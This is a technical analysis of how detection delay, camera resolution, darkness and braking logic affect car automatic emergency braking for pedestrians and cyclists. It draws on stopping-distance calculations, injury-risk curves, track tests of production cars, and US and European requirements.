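A delay adds the same distance on a wet road as on a dry one. The percentage increase in stopping distance is greatest at low speed. On a dry road, a one-second delay more than doubles the stopping distance at 30 km/h but increases it by less than half at 100 km/h.

The second table gives the impact speed for a car that would have stopped just in front of the pedestrian without the delay.

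| Speed | Dry, 0.1 s late | Dry, 0.5 s | Dry, 1 s | Wet, 0.1 s late | Wet, 0.5 s | Wet, 1 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 13 km/h | 29 km/h | 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 23 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 17 km/h | 38 km/h | 50 km/h | 13 km/h | 30 km/h | 42 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 20 km/h | 45 km/h | 64 km/h | 16 km/h | 35 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 24 km/h | 54 km/h | 76 km/h | 19 km/h | 42 km/h | 60 km/h |

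The impact speeds are lower on the wet road because a car there has to start braking from farther away, so the metres lost to a given delay are a smaller part of its braking distance. This is no advantage in practice, because the system has to confirm the pedestrian at that greater distance, where they appear smaller. If both cars confirm the pedestrian at the same distance, the one on the wet road hits them at a higher speed.

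### Slack and the critical delay

AEB is designed to brake late, so a system that confirms a pedestrian early usually waits before braking. With a TTC limit of 2 seconds, a car at 50 km/h starts braking 28 metres away, whether it confirmed the pedestrian at 55 metres or at 30. A detection delay postpones braking only if the car has already passed the point where braking has to start when it confirms the pedestrian.

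How much delay a car can afford follows from the stopping distance. Let D be the distance at which the detector could first find the pedestrian, and t₀ the fixed time between confirmation and effective full braking. If confirmation takes a further t seconds, the car can still stop as long as

v(t + t₀) + v²/(2a) ≤ D

The longest delay that satisfies this is the critical delay:

critical delay = D/v − v/(2a) − t₀

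The first term is the time to collision when the detector could first find the pedestrian. The other two are the times needed for braking and for the fixed delays. The critical delay is how long the car can take to confirm the pedestrian and still stop in time, so a negative value means that it can't stop in time even if it confirms the pedestrian at once.

Suppose, as before, that the detector can find people once they are 30 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the adult reaches that height at 58 metres and the child at 38 metres. Let t₀ be 0.5 seconds, most of which is due to the brakes.

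| Speed | Adult, dry | Child, dry | Adult, wet | Child, wet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 6.0 s | 3.6 s | 5.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 s | 1.4 s | 2.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 70 km/h | 1.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | −0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | −0.1 s | −0.9 s | −1.2 s | −1.9 s |

At 30 km/h, even a poor detector should have enough slack to confirm both people in time, provided they are in view. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the slack for the child is 1.4 seconds, half that for the adult but still ample for a detector that finds the child in most frames. At 70 km/h, the slack for the child falls to 0.3 seconds on a dry road, and there is none on a wet one. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a car that confirms each person the moment they reach 30 pixels still hits the adult at 28 km/h and the child at 70 km/h.

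Higher speed reduces the slack because the car reaches the pedestrian sooner and needs more time to brake. Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 km/h halves D/v and doubles v/(2a), which eliminates the adult's 2.8 seconds of slack.

The car can use this slack only if AEB starts braking early enough. With the same t₀, a fixed TTC limit of 2 seconds is enough to stop from 86 km/h on a dry road but only from 54 km/h on a wet one. Above those speeds, the car hits the pedestrian even if it confirmed them long before. A limit that rises with speed avoids this. Gong and Wang use the larger of 1.4 seconds and v/(2a), where a is a gentle deceleration of 3 m/s², which gives 2.3 seconds at 50 km/h. They use the limit to identify buses that braked too early, classifying the braking as a false positive if AEB triggers while the TTC is still above the limit.

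The critical delay is much shorter when the pedestrian steps out from behind something. In the US test with a child behind parked cars, the child comes into view about 1.6 seconds before impact. At 50 km/h on a dry road, this leaves a critical delay of 0.2 seconds, or six frames at 30 frames a second.

### How many frames fit into the slack

The critical delay limits how many chances the detector gets. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, turned this into a collision probability for robot arms that work next to people. They take the distance that the arm can still travel safely, subtract what it covers while it responds, and divide the rest by the distance it covers while the computer processes one frame. Rounded down, this gives the number of frames m. If the detector finds a hand with probability p in each frame, and the frames are independent, the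 probability that it misses the hand in all of them is

(1 − p)^m

One study compared three versions of the detector YOLOv7. The most accurate had a recall of 90.4% and took 48.8 ms per frame, while the fastest had a recall of 89.0% and took 30.3 ms. In critical situations, with the arm already close, the calculated collision probability was 0.55 for the most accurate version and 0.46 for the fastest. The gain in recall was too small to make up for processing fewer frames in the same time. These probabilities come from a model that assumes constant speeds, not from observed collisions.

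The same reasoning works for a car if the braking distance is also subtracted, so that m is the critical delay divided by the time per frame. For the child on an open road at 50 km/h, the critical delay is 1.4 seconds, or 41 frames. Even at p = 0.3, the chance of missing the child in all 41 frames is less than one in a million, and a slower but more accurate detector would do no harm.

That reassuring figure assumes that a single detection is enough. If the system requires three detections in a row, it has a 45% chance of failing to confirm the child within 41 frames at p = 0.3, and a 4% chance at p = 0.5. For the child behind the parked cars, with six frames, the chance of failure is 69% at p = 0.5 and 5% at p = 0.9. The confirmation rule can therefore matter far more than a few milliseconds of processing time. Like the earlier waiting times, these figures assume a constant p and independent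 frames.

### Detector confidence plotted against stopping distance

Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether detectors become confident while a car still has room to stop. They drove a simulated car at 30 mph (48 km/h) towards a stop sign, rather than a person, and averaged the confidence scores of five detectors, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The stopping distance was 25.55 metres, assuming a dry road and a reaction time of about one second. The car passed the test if the average reached 0.75 before the sign was that close and stayed above 0.75 from then on.

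In clear weather with nothing in front of the sign, the average passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, the average was close to zero at 25.55 metres and reached 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. With the same ambulance in rain, or in a mixture of cloud, rain and fog at night, it reached 0.75 at about 11 to 12 metres.

At 48 km/h, a car travels 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction time, so a car that confirms the sign at 13.55 metres reaches it before the brakes have noticeably slowed the car. If full braking began after 0.5 seconds instead, the car would still pass the sign at about 32 km/h.

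Average confidence didn't always rise as the car got closer. On a simulated rainy night, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to 0.55 three metres closer before reaching 0.75. The same thing happened with a real car at 10 mph (16 km/h), with a person standing partly in front of the sign. Average confidence stayed above 0.75 from 28 metres to about 12, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, and recovered at 7, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. Confirming an object early is of little use if the system then loses it. A tracker that keeps confirmed objects through short gaps would probably have kept the sign through this drop, but the NIST test had no tracker.

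At 25 mph (40 km/h), again with a person partly blocking the view, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres. The average reached 0.75 just before 13 metres. A human was driving, so the detections did not control the car. If a car had waited for this confirmation and then taken one second to react, it would have passed the sign at about 36 km/h.

These failures don't show how common such failures are, because Vassilev and colleagues picked them as case studies from 972 simulated combinations of weather and obstruction in the first set of tests and 1,056 in the second. A significant share of the combinations caused no trouble. The detectors were general-purpose and had not been retrained for driving, and an average of 0.75 across five of them is a demanding threshold. The simulator also simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. A stop sign has a fixed shape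 and colour and stands still, so the distances measured for it don't apply to pedestrians, although the same method can be used for them. A carmaker would learn more about the detection of a child dummy from a plot of confidence against distance, with the stopping distance marked on it, than from an average precision score.

### How long pedestrians were in view before real crashes

How often there is slack on real roads depends mainly on how long the camera could have seen the person. In *Time-to-collision analysis of pedestrian and pedal-cycle accidents*, Lenard, Welsh and Danton (2018) reconstructed the last three seconds before 175 pedestrian and 127 cyclist collisions with cars in two English regions. Investigators had gone to the scenes with the police between 2000 and 2010. The table gives the share of people who were in the driver's clear line of sight and their median distance from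 the car.

| Time before impact | Pedestrians in view | Median distance | Cyclists in view | Median distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 49% | 35 m | 70% | 22 m |
| 2 s | 62% | 23 m | 76% | 15 m |
| 1 s | 86% | 11 m | 85% | 8 m |

At 50 km/h on a dry road, braking and the fixed delays take 1.4 seconds. To confirm a pedestrian in time for the car to stop, a detector would therefore have had at least 0.6 seconds for the 62% in view 2 seconds before impact, and at least 1.6 seconds for those in view at 3 seconds. Even a perfect detector would have had no time for the 14% still hidden 1 second before impact. An earlier study of German crashes, which Lenard and colleagues cite, similarly found that half of all pedestrians were detectable 3 seconds before the crash, but that the time fell to less than 1 second for those behind an obstruction.

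Small image size was probably not the main obstacle to detection in most of these crashes. Three seconds before impact, the median distance was 35 metres, at which the adult in the running example is 50 pixels tall and the child 33. But a tenth of the pedestrians were more than 50 metres away then, where the child is at most 23 pixels tall, and 70 of the 175 pedestrians were aged 15 or under.

Crash simulations by Haus, Sherony and Gabler, in *Automatic Emergency Braking Sensor Configuration Effect on the Detection of U.S. Pedestrians*, gave a similar result. Extending the sensor's range from 20 to 100 metres hardly changed how many pedestrians it could detect before the crash, though they were visible for longer. Widening the field of view increased the number far more. The narrowest sensor, covering 10 degrees to each side, could detect 58% of the pedestrians, and the widest could detect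 up to 99%.

However, AEB has no reason to brake for a pedestrian who is in view but still walking along the pavement. Early confirmation still helps, because a system that has already confirmed and tracked the pedestrian can respond as soon as they turn towards the road, whereas one that hasn't must confirm them first. The English figures also describe what a driver could see, and a camera high behind the windscreen has a slightly different view.

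### What the impact speed means for the person hit

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) gives the latest US injury figures. It covers 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Monfort and Mueller weighted the sample to match national statistics because crash databases contain too many severe cases. The risk of a serious or fatal injury was 10% at an impact speed of 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. The risk of death was 10% at 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h.

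The published formula gives a risk for each delay in the 20-metre example. The figures are for a person aged 42, the sample average, and a vehicle of average height.

| Time before braking | Impact speed | Risk of serious or fatal injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.57 s | Stops in time | None from this car |
| 0.6 s | 9 km/h | 3% |
| 0.7 s | 19 km/h | 7% |
| 0.8 s | 26 km/h | 12% |
| 1.0 s | 35 km/h | 24% |
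| 1.2 s | 43 km/h | 38% |
| No braking | 50 km/h | 55% |

Impact speed rises fastest just after the delay becomes too long for the car to stop in time, but injury risk rises fastest later. Increasing the delay from 0.6 to 0.8 seconds adds 17 km/h to impact speed and 9 percentage points to injury risk, while increasing it from 1.0 to 1.2 seconds adds 7 km/h and 14 points. A car that brakes a full second after confirmation still hits the pedestrian, but the risk of serious injury is less than half what it would be without braking.

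These risks also depend considerably on age and vehicle shape. By the same formula, the risk at 26 km/h is about 23% for a 70-year-old, roughly twice that for a 42-year-old. Vehicle type matters little at 24 km/h, where the risk is 9.4% for a car of typical height and 10.8% for a typical pickup, but at 56 km/h the risks are 51.8% and 90.5%. A delay that raises the impact speed therefore increases the risk more when the vehicle has a tall front.

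The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) reports differing estimates of the impact speed at which a pedestrian has a 10% risk of serious injury. A German analysis from 2022 puts it at 29 km/h for a 46-year-old, while two other studies put it at 20 km/h. The US figure is 24 km/h, but Monfort and Mueller found that their curve for ordinary cars was close to the German one. They attribute much of the difference between the countries to the taller vehicles on US roads.

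For a 39-year-old cyclist, the German analysis puts the limit at a closing speed of 44 km/h. If the cyclist is riding towards the car at 15 km/h, the car reaches that limit at 29 km/h. Another study in the review puts the limit for cyclists at 20 km/h, the same as for pedestrians.

None of these curves gives the risk for the 1.15 m child. The German analysis left out everyone aged 14 or under, and Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16, because the height of a vehicle's front affects a short person differently. The front edge of the bonnet in their sample averaged 85 cm above the ground, about half the adult's height but nearly three-quarters of the child's.

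## What track tests of production cars show

On a test track, researchers can drive a production car at a soft dummy and record when the car warns its driver and when it brakes. They normally have no access to the detector's boxes and scores, so they can't time a first detection or a confirmation directly. The warning is the closest available measure, because the system must have confirmed the object by then. Braking usually starts later, and much of that extra delay is deliberate.

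### Bicycles and motorcycles ahead in the lane

Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues (2026) timed the warnings and braking of four cars for NHTSA in *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses*. The 2024 Cadillac Lyriq and 2023 Toyota Corolla combine a camera with radar, while the 2024 Subaru Crosstrek and 2024 Tesla Model 3 use only cameras to look ahead. Each car approached a bicycle or motorcycle dummy from behind, in daylight and without rain or fog. The dummy stood still, moved at 20 km/h or braked to a stop. The driver released the accelerator within 0.5 seconds of the warning and never pressed the brake. The researchers counted braking as started once the car was slowing at 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s².

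The table gives the average time to collision (TTC) for a stationary bicycle in the middle of the car's path, with the car travelling at 50 km/h. The distances are the TTC multiplied by the test speed, so they are approximate.

| Car | Runs | Warning | Start of braking | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subaru Crosstrek | 5 | 2.67 s (37.1 m) | 1.07 s (14.8 m) | No contact |
| Toyota Corolla | 5 | 2.20 s (30.6 m) | 1.12 s (15.5 m) | No contact |
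| Cadillac Lyriq | 4 | 2.53 s (35.1 m) | 1.04 s (14.5 m) | No contact |
| Tesla Model 3 | 1 | 1.86 s (25.8 m) | 0.48 s (6.6 m) | Hit at 28 km/h |

The Crosstrek, Corolla and Lyriq started braking within 0.08 seconds of each other, but their warning times varied much more, with the Lyriq's alone ranging from 2.06 to 3.00 seconds. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 12.1 metres to stop, so all three started braking close to the last possible moment. On average, each had confirmed the bicycle at least 15 metres earlier. The Model 3 hit the dummy even though it gave a warning with nearly 26 metres left, about twice the distance it needed to stop.

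#### A possible limit at 52 metres

The Crosstrek and the Corolla completed the most runs, and their warnings changed differently as speed rose. The table shows the averages for the same stationary bicycle.

| Speed | Crosstrek warning | Crosstrek braking | Corolla warning | Corolla braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 2.03 s (17 m) | 0.86 s (7 m) | 2.14 s (18 m) | 0.94 s (8 m) |
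| 50 km/h | 2.67 s (37 m) | 1.07 s (15 m) | 2.20 s (31 m) | 1.12 s (16 m) |
| 60 km/h | 3.13 s (52 m) | 1.16 s (19 m) | 2.18 s (36 m) | 1.28 s (21 m) |
| 70 km/h | 2.68 s (52 m) | 1.17 s (23 m) | 2.13 s (41 m) | 1.47 s (29 m) |
| 80 km/h | 2.32 s (52 m) | 1.19 s (26 m) | 2.03 s (45 m) | 1.61 s (36 m) |

From 30 to 70 km/h, the Corolla warned at a nearly constant time before impact. A fixed time-to-collision limit in the software would produce the same pattern, so the warnings at these speeds are weak evidence of how far away the car could detect the bicycle.

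Up to 60 km/h, the Crosstrek warned earlier as its speed increased. Above that speed, the warning time shrank but the warning distance stayed at 52 metres. A detector that needs a minimum pixel height would produce this pattern, because the bicycle reaches that height at the same distance whatever the car's speed. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.80 m cyclist 52 metres away is 35 pixels tall and 10 wide. The Crosstrek's cameras may have a different focal length, so these pixel counts are only illustrative. The car warned at similar distances in other tests, at 51 to 56 metres for stationary motorcycles approached at 60 and 70 km/h, and at about 49 metres for a moving bicycle when the gap was closing at 60 km/h.

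This result fits an effect of size better than any other in these track tests, but two other causes are plausible. The Crosstrek measures distance with a pair of cameras, so its software may disregard anything too far away to measure well. Subaru may also have set a maximum distance for warnings. According to Cadillac's manual, for example, the Lyriq's automatic braking can detect vehicles up to about 60 metres away, and its warnings work up to about 110 metres. Driving the Crosstrek at a car-shaped target at 80 km/h would help separate these causes. If it warned from much farther away than 52 metres, the bicycle's small size would be the most likely reason for the limit.

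The Crosstrek's collisions resulted from late braking, even if size did limit the warnings. In all three runs at 80 km/h, it hit the bicycle at 25 to 31 km/h. It warned with 52 metres left and needed about 31 metres to stop at 8 m/s², but it started braking with only 26 metres left. The Corolla warned about 7 metres later than the Crosstrek but started braking about 9 metres earlier. It avoided the bicycle in four of five runs and touched it at 3 km/h in the other.

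### When size stays the same but the response changes

The same dummy at the same distance covers the same number of pixels, so any difference in a car's response must have another cause. In the clearest example, the Model 3 approached one make of bicycle dummy at closing speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. It warned 2.9 to 3.5 seconds before impact when the bicycle was moving, but only 1.4 to 1.9 seconds before when it was stationary. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the warning came at about 44 metres for the moving bicycle and 26 metres for the stationary one.

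The Model 3 could therefore detect a bicycle of that size from at least 44 metres. Its later warning for the stationary bicycle must have had another cause, such as requiring more evidence before warning about stationary objects, which are a common source of false alarms. The Crosstrek warned at 2.67 seconds for the stationary bicycle and 2.63 for the moving one, almost no difference.

Detection of a motorcycle and a bicycle differed little at 50 km/h. Forkenbrock and colleagues drove the Crosstrek and the Corolla toward a stationary motorcycle target from the same manufacturer as the bicycle target. The Crosstrek warned 0.10 seconds later for the motorcycle than for the bicycle, and the Corolla 0.01 seconds later, but both cars started braking 0.02 to 0.03 seconds earlier for the motorcycle. This is a weak test of the effect of size because, from behind, the rider makes up much of the visible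 shape of either vehicle. A car-shaped target at the same speeds would provide a stronger test, but this series did not include one.

Every run in the study produced a warning, but in some the car barely braked. In one test, the Corolla followed a motorcycle at 50 km/h with a gap of 40 metres, and the motorcycle then braked to a stop. The Corolla avoided contact in all 20 runs with one make of motorcycle dummy, but hit the other make in 5 of 16 runs, at 47 to 50 km/h. In three of those crashes, the car warned the driver about 2 seconds before impact, but its deceleration never reached 0.25 g.

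The two makes of motorcycle differ in shape and in how they reflect radar, which the Corolla partly relies on, but the study could not establish the cause. Confirmation that was enough for a warning was evidently not enough for braking. A system may require stronger evidence before it brakes because an unnecessary emergency stop is more dangerous than a false warning.

At 10 km/h, the Crosstrek hit a stationary motorcycle in all three runs with one combination of dummy and position, although it avoided a collision with the same combination in every run from 20 to 60 km/h. At 10 km/h it warned when the motorcycle was about 3 metres away and would have filled much of the image, so small size can't have been the problem.

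Results also varied between runs that were meant to be identical. At 60 km/h, the Lyriq warned of one bicycle dummy at 47 metres in the first run and avoided it. In the next two runs, it warned at 25 and 29 metres and hit the dummy at 9 and 6 km/h. Chance failures to detect the dummy while the system was confirming it would produce this kind of scatter, but so would small changes in light or steering. The Lyriq and the Model 3 usually had only two runs under each set of conditions, and Forkenbrock and colleagues did not test whether any differences were statistically significant. Small gaps between these two cars and the others are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

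### From a dummy's appearance to full braking

When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, there is less reason for the AEB to delay braking, so response time better reflects how quickly the system can detect the pedestrian and brake. *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems* (Taylor, 2024) measured this time for ten cars built between 2019 and 2022, to help crash investigators tell whether a driver or the AEB had braked. In dry daylight, an adult dummy walked at 5 km/h from behind an opaque fence as the car approached at 32 or 48 km/h. Response time ran from when half of the dummy was visible, 1.4 to 1.8 seconds before impact, to when the car reached full braking.

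The median response time was 1.17 seconds. The fastest tenth of the runs took 0.88 seconds or less, and the slowest tenth took 1.50 seconds or more. At 48 km/h, a car travels almost 16 metres in 1.17 seconds, and the cars typically lost only about 3 km/h in that time. These figures cover 195 runs and exclude another 12 in which the car did not brake. All 12 involved the Land Rover Discovery Sport or the Volkswagen Golf. Taylor notes that the cause could be a fault in the individual hired car, such as poor calibration after a windscreen replacement.

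The response time includes detection, confirmation, the decision to brake and the build-up of brake pressure. In Gruber and colleagues' simulations, the brakes took about 0.5 seconds to reach 8 m/s². If these cars' brakes were similar, about 0.6 or 0.7 seconds of the median response time remained for the other steps. A current driving computer takes only about 0.3 seconds from camera shutter to planned path, so confirmation and deliberate waiting probably took up some of that remaining time.

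Most of these times are too long to avoid hitting the child in the US test, who comes into view about 22 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it has to reach full braking within about 0.8 seconds to stop in time. Only 6% of Taylor's runs were that fast. With very good tyres and brakes that deliver 1 g, the car would have almost 1 second, and about a fifth of the runs would have been fast enough. The cars in this study predate the US standard, and newer ones may respond faster.

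Differences between cars were large. The BMW iX took 0.87 seconds on average and the Golf took 1.63 seconds. At 48 km/h, a car travels 10 metres in the extra time. Both have a camera and radar, and the tests used the same dummy for both. Taylor found no consistent difference between cars with cameras alone and those that also had radar.

Part of the difference in response time between the fastest and slowest cars may come from the test itself. Taylor generally placed the fence farther from the car's path for cars that responded more slowly, which brought the dummy into view earlier. For example, a car that always reaches full braking 0.5 seconds before impact would have a measured response time of 0.9 seconds if the dummy appeared 1.4 seconds before impact, but 1.3 seconds if it appeared 1.8 seconds before.

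The individual results show a possible effect of distance. The average response time was 1.14 seconds at 32 km/h and 1.23 seconds at 48 km/h, and nine of the ten cars responded more slowly at the higher speed. At 48 km/h, the car is farther away when the dummy appears, so the dummy is only two-thirds as tall in the image. But with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it would still be 73 to 93 pixels tall, far above the sizes at which detection becomes unreliable. The fence's position also changed with the test speed. The extra 0.1 seconds is therefore poor evidence that size affects response time. A proper test would use dummies of different heights at the same distance.

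### Darkness and high-visibility clothing

About 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to the American Automobile Association's (AAA) *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). AAA first ran its night test in 2019. On an unlit track, a car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing its path. The Honda Accord, Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3 of that time hit the dummy in all 16 runs, at roughly the full test speed and without giving a warning.

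In 2025, AAA repeated the test with newer versions of the same four models. The dummy was about 1.8 m tall, started 4 m from the centre of the car's path and walked across it at 5 km/h. It wore either ordinary clothes or the high-visibility shirt and trousers of a US road worker, which combine fluorescent fabric with reflective strips. At night, the cars had only their dipped headlights for light. The driver released the accelerator at the warning and did not brake.

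The table shows the dummy's average distance when the car issued a warning, and how many times in five runs the car avoided the dummy. The average excludes runs without a warning.

| Car | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda Accord | 18.0 m, 5 of 5 | 17.8 m, 5 of 5 | 9.5 m, 2 of 5 | No warning, 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 22.0 m, 5 of 5 | 23.1 m, 5 of 5 | 22.3 m, 5 of 5 | 21.9 m, 5 of 5 |
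| Chevrolet Malibu | 18.5 m, 5 of 5 | 21.2 m, 5 of 5 | 10.8 m, 1 of 5 | 14.3 m, 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 25.2 m, 3 of 5 | 23.2 m, 4 of 5 | 25.5 m, 4 of 5 | 26.8 m, 5 of 5 |

With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the four cars avoided it in 12 of 20 night runs, compared with none of 16 in 2019. The improvement varied between cars. Darkness made no difference to the Camry's warnings, but it shortened the Accord's average warning distance by 8.5 metres, or 0.8 seconds at 40 km/h, even excluding the two runs in which the Accord gave no warning. It shortened the Malibu's by 7.7 metres.

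The dummy was the same height by day and by night, so its size can't explain these losses. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it would be 100 pixels tall in the image when the Accord warned by day and 190 pixels tall when it warned at night. This difference suggests that low contrast against the unlit background delayed detection. The Camry's results show that a production car can overcome this problem at 40 km/h. The test does not show how well the Camry would do at higher speeds, where it would have to detect the dummy from farther away with the same headlights.

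The dummy's crossing speed also affects when a car warns. Two seconds before impact, a dummy walking at 5 km/h is 2.8 metres from the middle of the car's path and not yet in front of the car. By day, most warnings came 1.5 to 2.4 seconds before impact. The cars may have detected the dummy well before they warned, and waited to warn until its predicted path crossed their own.

#### What reflective clothing changes

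High-visibility clothing had no harmful effect by day, but at night its effect depended on the car. The Accord warned and braked in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothes, the Accord never warned or braked, and it hit the dummy at about 40 km/h in every run. The Malibu avoided the dummy three times when it wore high-visibility clothes and once when it wore ordinary clothes.

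With only five runs per condition, these differences could be due to chance. The Accord responded in 3 of its 10 night runs, all with the pedestrian in ordinary clothing. If clothing made no difference, the probability of all three falling in that group would be 1 in 12. The Malibu's improvement from one to three is even weaker evidence. But the Accord's result agrees with a separate January 2025 study, cited by AAA, in which the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, found that some systems were less likely to recognise pedestrians in high-visibility clothing.

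AAA did not investigate the cause. Reflective strips may send so much of the headlights' light back to the camera that it records a few bright bands with a dark gap between them, which a network trained on few such images may not recognise as a person. Strong reflections could also make the camera shorten its exposure, which would darken the rest of the body. Both explanations are consistent with the clothing doing no harm by day, when the whole body is well lit. Since the clothing doesn't change the dummy's height, a camera with more pixels might not solve the problem.

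### Why braking starts later than detection

Detection delay alone doesn't determine when a car brakes, because a car that warns early can still brake late. In AAA's tests, the Model 3 warned farther from the dummy, on average, than any of the other cars in all four conditions, but when it braked automatically, it started only 2 to 5 metres away. In daylight with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it didn't brake automatically at all. It slowed only because the electric motor produced up to 0.2 g of braking after the driver released the accelerator.

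This gentle slowing can't have stopped the car in time, because a car braking at 0.2 g from 40 km/h needs about 31 metres to stop, and the Model 3 warned at 24 to 27 metres. In the three runs without contact, it came within 14 to 22 centimetres of the dummy, so the dummy had presumably just walked clear. In the other two, it hit the dummy at 26 km/h. The automatic brakes didn't contribute to avoiding contact in any of the three runs, although a table of avoided crashes records them as successes.

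The Malibu's five night runs with high-visibility clothing show that warning and braking can be only loosely linked, even in the same car. In the run with the earliest warning, at 18.1 metres, braking started at 6.1 metres, the latest of the five, and the car hit the dummy at 17 km/h. In the run with the latest warning, at 10.9 metres, braking started at 7.8 metres and the car stopped in time. In the run that ended in a collision, the system may have lost track of the dummy after the warning, or its estimate of the dummy's path may have been less certain.

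Manufacturers have good reason to make the car brake late, since the driver or the pedestrian may still prevent the crash. On the Corolla, the time to collision at which braking started rose from 0.94 seconds at 30 km/h to 1.61 seconds at 80 km/h, roughly in line with the time needed for braking. On the Crosstrek, it barely increased at speeds above 60 km/h. If both cars followed programmed limits on when to start braking, the Crosstrek's limit was too short for 80 km/h, and a better detector would not have prevented its collisions.

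The Corolla and the Lyriq have both radar and cameras. Either sensor may have detected the bicycle first, and the system may then have waited for the other to confirm it. The timing of the warning and braking doesn't show which sensor caused the delay. Results from cars with only cameras are easier to interpret, but they still include the time the software takes to decide whether the object is a threat.

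Drivers can also change the timing of warnings. Forkenbrock and colleagues chose the latest setting, but accidentally left the Lyriq on its earliest setting for the bicycle tests. AAA used the default or a middle setting, so the warning distances from the two studies are not comparable, even for the Model 3, which both tested. A later warning can also lead to a harder impact in these tests, because the driver keeps the accelerator pressed until the warning sounds.

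A missing warning is better evidence of a detection failure than late braking. When the Accord hit the dummy at full speed without warning, its system probably never confirmed the dummy as a threat. When the Model 3 warned at 25 metres but braked only at 3, it had detected the dummy in plenty of time. Both results would count mainly as failures to avoid a pedestrian in crash statistics or a star rating, even though the Accord needs better detection in the dark and the Model 3 needs to brake earlier.

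### What regulations and ratings require

In the pedestrian tests of US standard No. 127, the car must avoid the dummy at every speed from 10 km/h up to a maximum that depends on the scenario. When the obstacle is a stationary car, the maximum is 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake and 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. The crossing, standing and walking-away tests with an adult dummy take place both in daylight and in the dark, but the child test only in daylight.

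The table shows how large each target would appear at the last moment the system could confirm it and still brake in time. The sizes are based on the running example's focal length of 1,000 pixels, braking at 8 m/s², and 0.5 seconds between confirmation and full braking.

| Target | Highest test speed | Latest confirmation | Pixel height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child from behind parked cars | 50 km/h | 19 m | 60 |
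| Adult crossing | 60 km/h | 26 m | 68 |
| Adult standing in the lane | 55 km/h | 22 m | 79 |
| Adult walking away at 5 km/h | 65 km/h | 26 m | 68 |
| Stationary car, driver not braking | 80 km/h | 42 m | 34 |

A detector that missed everyone under 55 pixels tall could in principle pass all of these pedestrian tests. With the same camera, it would first detect an adult at 32 metres, a distance that a car at 100 km/h covers in 1.1 seconds. The standard requires automatic braking for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h, but doesn't require the car to avoid hitting them at that speed. It is therefore a much harder test of handling occlusion, darkness and quick braking than of detecting small, distant people.

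The night tests are demanding by current standards. AAA's test with ordinary clothing closely resembles the US night test for a crossing adult, but AAA ran it well below the US test's maximum speed of 60 km/h. Of the four cars, only the Camry avoided the dummy every time. The US standard has no test with a bicycle or motorcycle, although the NHTSA study showed that its procedures for cars can be adapted to both. AAA also urges regulators to add more night scenarios and tests with high-visibility clothing.

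NHTSA's proposal to move the deadline from 2029 to 2031 is not yet final. The extension would let manufacturers keep selling, for two more years, new cars that fail to detect pedestrians at night, but it would also give them time to reduce false alarms before making their systems more sensitive.

The European Union requires new cars and vans to brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. Taylor explains that the requirement applied to new models from 2024 and to all new cars and vans from 2026. Euro NCAP's ratings go further than the legal minimum and have included pedestrian tests since 2016. In its February 2024 protocol, a child dummy emerged from behind parked cars as the test car approached at up to 60 km/h. At that speed, the car would have to confirm the child while it was still at least 26 metres away. In the running example, the child is 45 pixels tall at that distance, compared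 with 60 pixels in the US test.

The same protocol included cyclists riding ahead in the lane and cyclists crossing from the side, some from behind an obstruction. Crossing cyclists test a camera's field of view as well as its resolution. If a cyclist at 15 km/h and a car at 40 km/h are on a collision course at right angles, the cyclist stays about 21 degrees to the side of the car's direction of travel until they meet. A telephoto camera with a 30-degree view covers 15 degrees to each side and would miss the cyclist for the whole approach.

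## Ways to confirm small objects earlier, and their costs

The most direct way to find a distant child earlier is to give the detector more pixels. In *Leveraging the Edge and Cloud for V2X-Based Real-Time Object Detection*, Hawlader, Robinet and Frank (2023) trained three versions of YOLOv5 on images from the Carla driving simulator. The table shows the average precision of each at a minimum overlap of 0.5.

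| Version | Input size | Pedestrians | Vehicles | Traffic lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 640 × 640 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Large | 640 × 640 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Large, high-resolution | 1,280 × 1,280 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

From the smallest version to the largest, the score rose by 0.51 for pedestrians and only 0.10 for vehicles. Most of the pedestrian gain probably came from resolution, because a bigger network at the same input resolution added only 0.06. The high-resolution network also had more parameters than that bigger network (76 million vs. 46 million), so resolution may not explain all of the remaining gain. The images showed a simulated town in clear daylight, and the gain may be smaller on real streets.

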